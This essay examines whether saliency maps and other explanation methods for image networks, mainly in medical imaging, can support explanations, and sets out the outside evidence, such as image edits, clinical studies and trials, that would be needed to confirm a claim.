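Running the network again adds context from outside the map, and some researchers argue that a reading of a map should not count as an explanation without it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that interpreted saliency maps of networks that play Atari video games. All 46 were claims that the network was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour. Further experiments supported only three.

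They then tested three such readings on CNNs trained to play two games, using software that let them change the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggests that the network had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the bright area should follow the gap when the wall moves sideways, but it didn't, and its brightness depended on where the gap was. This counts against the reading, but the test compares maps with other maps. Measuring where the network sent the ball would have been more direct.

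The other game was Amidar, in which the player avoids enemies in a maze. The saliency map often highlighted the displayed score, so the researchers reset the score at intervals, made it random, froze it or made it count down. The network played worse to varying degrees, but the score's brightness on the map barely changed. The map therefore correctly indicated that the score mattered, but was a poor guide to how much. Over 1,000 frames, the brightness of enemies had no consistent relationship with their distance from the player, although they had seemed to get brighter as they approached. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect on their brightness.

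Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps should be used to explore a network's behaviour, not to explain it. They recommend writing each interpretation of a map in a fixed form that gives the highlighted object, what the network has supposedly learned about it and the behaviour that should follow. They also warn against edits that change more than intended. For example, moving the player to test its response to an enemy also changes the player's distance from everything else.

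Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make a similar demand in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* and extend it to pictures of single units. They improve a claim in steps, starting with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network, which is too vague to test. The next version, "We should find such neurons", is testable, but finding them wouldn't show that they do anything. A better version predicts that switching them off reduces accuracy. The strongest version predicts that switching off curve detectors reduces accuracy on round objects in particular, by an amount that matches how selective the detectors are. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies on combinations of units, and a test that could favour the rival.

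In earlier experiments, networks trained with a penalty on units that respond to particular classes mostly didn't need such units. A clear picture of a "cat" unit may therefore describe something the network could do without. For a neuron that responds to random static, the search for a best input may produce an even grey square. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concede that visualisation alone will never give a satisfactory understanding of a network.

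Leavitt and Morcos don't want to abandon intuition, and a picture can be a good source of hypotheses. Maps suggested the hypotheses about the horse tag and the side markers, and experiments then confirmed them, but those maps looked no different from maps that have misled people.

### Testing a reading of an enlarged heart

Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a high score for an enlarged heart, and the saliency map highlights the heart. The map is consistent with at least two explanations. The network may respond to the width of the heart alone, or it may compare the heart with the chest, as a radiologist would. The difference matters for a large patient whose heart is wide but in proportion.

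An engineer can write down what each reading predicts before editing anything. If the heart is 100 pixels wide and the chest 180, the predictions might be:

| Edit | Heart | Chest | Score if only the heart matters | Score if the network compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the chest only | 100 | 220 | No change | Falls |
| Enlarge both by 10% | 110 | 198 | Rises | Little or no change |
| Stretch the shoulders only | 100 | 180 | No change | No change |

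The last edit, stretching the shoulders, is a control. If it changes the score as much as the other edits do, the network is reacting to the stretching, and the test can't show which reading is right. The engineer also has to decide in advance how large a change counts. One option is to use how much the score normally varies between two X-rays of the same patient taken on the same day.

The engineer then makes the edits on, say, 100 X-rays with high scores and runs the network on each version. If widening the chest lowers most of the scores and enlarging both the heart and chest doesn't change them, the network probably compares the two. If widening the chest has no effect but enlarging both raises the scores, the network probably measures the heart alone. If the scores fall after the first edit and clearly rise after the second, that would suggest the network does some of both. Widening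 the chest also stretches the lungs, so the engineer should check that a change in lung texture doesn't explain the result.

Even a clean result would not show how the network compares the heart's width with the chest's. A network that divides the heart's width by the chest's would get 0.56 for the original X-ray, 0.45 after the first edit and 0.56 after the second. One that subtracts half the chest's width from the heart's would get 10, −10 and 11. Both fit the prediction for a comparison, and distinguishing the two methods would require a wider range of heart and chest sizes.

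## Evidence from outside the network

Suppose edits to an X-ray show that a network scores heart enlargement as a radiologist would, by dividing the heart's width by the chest's. A doctor still has to decide what a ratio of 0.56 means for a particular patient, and that depends partly on how the X-ray was taken. X-rays normally pass through a standing patient from back to front, with the heart near the detector. They pass from front to back through a patient who is too ill to leave bed, so the heart is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. A ratio of 0.56 is therefore weaker evidence of an enlarged heart on a bedside X-ray, but the saliency map could look the same in both cases.

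### Deciding about one patient

On a saliency map of a chest X-ray, a bright patch over the lower left lung doesn't show what the network detected there. Even if the network detected a pale shadow, the shadow might be pneumonia, fluid from heart failure or an old scar. An X-ray from last year could identify the scar, but the saliency map doesn't include that earlier image.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that failures of explanation methods can cause problems when doctors make decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, on the developers' own data and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explanations from medical AI. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) adds that clinicians may mistake an explanation based on correlations for a causal one.

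### What clinicians asked for

Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, studied what doctors want to know besides the explanation itself. Their model predicted whether someone newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes would develop chronic kidney disease (CKD) within a year. Its inputs were diagnosis codes, age group and sex, so its explanations ranked entries in a table, not regions of an image. A dashboard showed the risk, the features behind it and relevant sentences that a language model had found in diabetes guidelines. Four medical experts discussed the results for 20 typical patients, and their questions went well beyond the ranking:

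| What they wanted | Example |
|---|---|
| A link between the feature and the disease | "how does a skull fracture elevate CKD risk?" |
| Something to act on | "what factors can be changed?" |
| The patient's history | How kidney function had changed over time |
| Wider medical knowledge | Which of the patient's drugs could harm the kidneys |

A more faithful ranking would not have answered any of these questions. However, the study is small, and the researchers who identified the themes had also worked on the system. They didn't test whether the extra information improved decisions. That information could also be irrelevant. On 71 questions about how other diseases relate to diabetes, the best unmodified language model's first answer was relevant only 47% of the time.

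Less evidence exists about what doctors want to know besides a heatmap. The trainee doctors in *Co-Annotator* asked for a reason beside each marked point on an eye scan. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its users, which developers have to test with those users. A radiologist may want the previous scan, while an engineer may want to know which scanner produced the image. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still lists insufficient clinical validation among the weaknesses of explanation methods.

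### From the network to the disease

Scientists also use explanations to learn about diseases. They may reason that if a network predicts a disease accurately, and a faithful map shows that it relies on some feature, the feature must be part of how the disease works. Oh and Jin reject this inference, for the following reasons:

1. Predictive reliability compares the network's predictions with outcomes, such as which patients turned out to have the disease. A good record is a reason to believe the next prediction.
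2. Faithfulness compares the explanation with the network.
3. A claim about the disease's structure, meaning its causal or mechanistic organisation, requires the network to work as the disease does.
4. Neither comparison uses any information about that structure. Two networks can therefore do equally well on both comparisons even if only one works as the disease does.

Combining or tightening the two standards therefore cannot identify the right network. Oh and Jin illustrate this with three cases. The easiest to detect is a cue that fails elsewhere, like the side markers in the COVID-19 X-rays, because the network's accuracy falls at a new hospital.

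A cue that accompanies the disease at every hospital is harder to detect. Suppose one network detects diseased lung and another detects how staff positioned the patient. If sick and healthy patients are always positioned differently, both networks give the same answer for every patient, however many hospitals take part. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two networks. Researchers would have to create that image by editing, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either way, they must already know something about the disease or hospital practice.

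Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a network that is right about every possible input and uses no spurious cue. It could still work differently from the disease, because different procedures can produce the same results. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) describes two programs that compute factorials. To find 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, one program works out 3 × 2 × 1 and multiplies the result by 4, while the other keeps a running product of 1, 2, 6 and 24. Nobody could tell from the answers which program produced them. If a disease resembled one procedure and the network the other, a faithful account of the network would be wrong about the disease. A scientist whose network matched the disease would reach a true conclusion, but only by luck.

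One reply is to build medical knowledge into the network, for example by making it measure the heart and chest before it computes a score. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe something real, but point out that the designers supplied that structure. The network could also still measure the heart in a way unrelated to anatomy. McCormick (2026) makes a related statistical argument in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*. In the high-dimensional data where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms fit the same observations, so accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are not enough to identify the mechanism.

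The argument correctly describes what the two standards can establish by themselves, but accuracy is still some evidence about structure. Suppose a researcher has ten equally likely explanations for a network's success, one of them a genuine sign of disease and nine of them spurious cues. If the network stays accurate at new hospitals where six of the spurious cues no longer work, the probability of the genuine sign rises from 10% to 25%. Oh and Jin would point out that the list and the starting probabilities came from outside the network, but the accuracy tests still changed the odds.

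### How-possibly and how-actually claims

A how-possibly claim gives a possible cause of something, and a how-actually claim gives the real one. Sullivan illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows that mild individual preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism, but not that they did. It took years for studies of real populations to provide limited evidence that preferences are an actual cause.

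Sullivan calls the missing element link uncertainty, meaning a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between a model and the thing it represents. She argues that link uncertainty, rather than the obscurity of a network's inner workings, is the main obstacle to learning about the world from it. To support this, she compares three equally obscure networks:

- **Skin cancer.** One network classified photographs of moles. Doctors already knew that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link uncertainty was low.
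- **Medical records.** Another network, Deep Patient, predicted many diseases from patients' records but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors routinely screen for diabetes, so the frequency of tests didn't distinguish the patients who had it. The network may therefore have been tracking doctors' decisions as well as disease.
- **Faces.** A third network distinguished gay from heterosexual people in dating-site photographs, with an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming, and the link uncertainty was very high.

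The comparison supports Sullivan's point that a network's accuracy and obscurity don't determine what scientists can learn from it. But knowing that moles are informative doesn't show that this network used the mole rather than, say, a ruler beside it. Sullivan relies on saliency maps to help rule out such proxies, and thinks this general knowledge of how a network works is enough. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues give reason for more caution, because gradient maps often highlighted a hospital tag whether or not the network used it.

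Oh and Jin are stricter about how-possibly claims. They hold that even a faithful map doesn't distinguish features of the disease from accidents of the training data. A highlighted feature becomes a serious candidate only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems scientists already understand, or can be tested empirically. The last condition is easy to meet, since a researcher could test even whether side markers cause pneumonia. In practice, researchers rely mostly on existing medical knowledge to decide which candidates are worth testing.

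Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. In her view, the models' patterns already have empirical support, but scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind them. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". Her account fits the skin cancer network well, but it is a poorer fit for a network that relies on side markers, because the pattern may not hold at another hospital.

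### The case for explanations

Oh defended explanation methods in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) before co-writing the critique with Jin. He argues that scientists often learn from simplified models that are not strictly true, and can learn from approximate explanations in the same way if they state the limits and test the results. They can draw a hypothesis about the world from an explanation, use medical knowledge to help interpret it, and confirm or reject it with new measurements.

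His main example is Klein and colleagues' study of microscope images of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin. The explanations indicated that the best network relied instead on two other types of hormone-producing cell and on nerve tissue. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that fat cells were closer to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, in people with diabetes. Their analysis controlled for age, sex and body mass index.

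These measurements don't depend on the network, so they are evidence about the tissue even if the explanations are unfaithful. They show only an association, and the suggestion that fat cells affect the islets through chemical signals is still a how-possibly claim. Oh concedes that his defence relies mainly on this one study and that he has no measurable standard for how approximate an explanation is allowed to be.

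He also replies to Ghassemi and colleagues, who fear that people will draw overconfident conclusions from explanations. He says that human experts are prone to the same bias, and that nobody proposes giving up their explanations. This is a weak defence of heatmaps, because a bias in human experts does not show that a heatmap would help to correct it. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also respond to critics who doubt these methods.

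Other defenders make more limited claims. According to Oh and Jin, Zednik recommends explanation methods for scientific exploration rather than for explanation. Durán, a reliabilist, holds that a dependable process can justify a belief even if nobody can explain how the process works. Oh and Jin agree with him about prediction. A doctor can have good reason to believe a network's pneumonia score because of the network's record with similar patients, without knowing why the score is right.

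The sharpest contrast seems to be with *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), which argues that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract from the internal computations. An extracted explanation has to match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. The paper also argues that networks succeed on new data to the extent that they learn structure in the world, which suggests that studying the network would reveal that structure.

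Much of this conflict comes from the word "structure". Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it for any regularity that allows a shorter description of the data. In the X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues, the metal tokens that identified the hospital were structure in this sense, because they helped to predict the label, but they weren't part of the structure of pneumonia in Oh and Jin's sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state that they aim to explain networks, and that the field of application is secondary.

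### Where the parties differ

Most of these authors are defending or attacking different claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The network will be right about similar patients | Its record with such patients | Ghassemi and colleagues, Durán |
| The network relies on this feature | Edits to the image or the network | Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
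| The feature may be a sign of disease | Support from theory, or a test that could reject it | Sullivan, Zednik, Oh |
| The feature is part of how the disease works | Studies of the disease itself | Oh and Jin |

People still disagree about whether doctors should have explanations as well as a well-tested network. The patient-positioning example shows that validation can miss a network's reliance on a cue that holds everywhere. This reliance may do no harm for years, but the network could fail as soon as hospitals change how they position patients. An explanation that revealed the cue might give earlier warning, but a heatmap of the patient's body wouldn't necessarily show that the network was responding to positioning.

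There is also no agreed standard for how much outside evidence is enough. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that the answer depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. A hospital deciding whom to treat needs much stronger evidence than a researcher choosing the next laboratory experiment, who can act on a weak hint.

### A possible new sign in the retina

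Suppose a CNN predicts kidney disease from photographs of the retina, and its saliency maps highlight sharp bends in small blood vessels. An engineer edits the photographs to straighten the bends, and the predicted scores fall. Straightening healthy-looking vessels elsewhere by the same amount has no effect. This is good evidence that the network uses the bends, but it doesn't show that they are a sign of kidney disease.

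Researchers first need a definition of a sharp bend that people can apply without the network. They could then ask specialists who don't know the diagnoses to look for bends in photographs of 1,000 new people:

| Age group | Bends among people with kidney disease | Bends among people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 46 of 460 (10%) |
| 60 and over | 80 of 160 (50%) | 170 of 340 (50%) |
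| All | 84 of 200 (42%) | 216 of 800 (27%) |

Overall, bends are more common in people with kidney disease, but within each age group they are equally common in people with and without it, so in these figures the bends are a sign of age. A network could still use them to predict kidney disease better than chance, because the disease is more common in older people. A map that highlighted the bends would then be faithful to the network, but they would not be a new sign of the disease.

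If a difference remained within age groups, the next step would be to check the anatomy. A sharper scan could show whether the vessels really bend or whether the camera distorts them. Specialists could also check whether kidney disease is known to damage small vessels in a way that bends them. A plausible mechanism would make the sign more credible, but people can often think of one after seeing the result. It would be better to predict where else the damage should appear and look there.

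The researchers would then test the sign in new populations chosen to test other explanations, since data from another thousand patients at similar hospitals might lead to the same mistake. High blood pressure can damage both the kidneys and the retina, so they should compare people with similar blood pressure, some with kidney disease and some without. They should also include clinics that photograph everyone with the same camera. If the bends still distinguish the groups, neither blood pressure nor the choice of camera is likely to be the whole explanation.

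A clinical trial would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign people with early kidney disease to usual care, with or without a drug that slows the disease, and photograph their retinas before and after. Fewer new bends in the group given the drug would suggest that the bends depend on the disease. But if the drug also lowers blood pressure, it might protect the retina directly. To test for this, a third group could take a different drug that lowers blood pressure equally but doesn't otherwise protect the kidneys.

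Researchers need more of this evidence for some claims than for others. If the bends helped predict kidney disease in new populations, doctors could use them to decide whom to test, even if nobody knew the mechanism. To claim that the same damage causes both the bends and the kidney disease, researchers would also need the evidence from anatomy and intervention.

### Checking for a known cue

An engineer might object that finding a fault requires much less outside evidence than this. For example, an engineer can edit the side marker out of an X-ray and see whether the network's pneumonia score changes, without a patient trial or a theory of pneumonia.

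The objection is largely right, because the question is about the network and can be answered by editing. But someone still has to judge whether the cue is spurious. CHAI, a British research group on causality in health-care AI, gives an example in *Causality in Explainable AI*. A network correctly classified a brain scan as containing a tumour, but the explanation highlighted the eyeball, which affected the network's output but obviously hadn't caused the tumour. Networks for brain imaging commonly have this flaw, and developers now often remove the eyes and skull from scans before training.

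Whether a feature counts as genuine evidence depends on anatomy. A tumour behind the eye can push the eyeball forward, so for some patients the eyeball's position is genuine evidence. It also depends on the network's purpose. A network that relies on chest tubes is useless for finding collapsed lungs that nobody has treated yet, because those patients have no tube. But if the hospital wants a list of every device visible on an X-ray, the network should respond to the tube. The saliency map and the engineer's edits could be identical in both cases.

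If removing the side marker changes many of the scores, the hospital can withdraw the network without further medical research. If the scores don't change, the audit shows only that the network doesn't rely on that marker.
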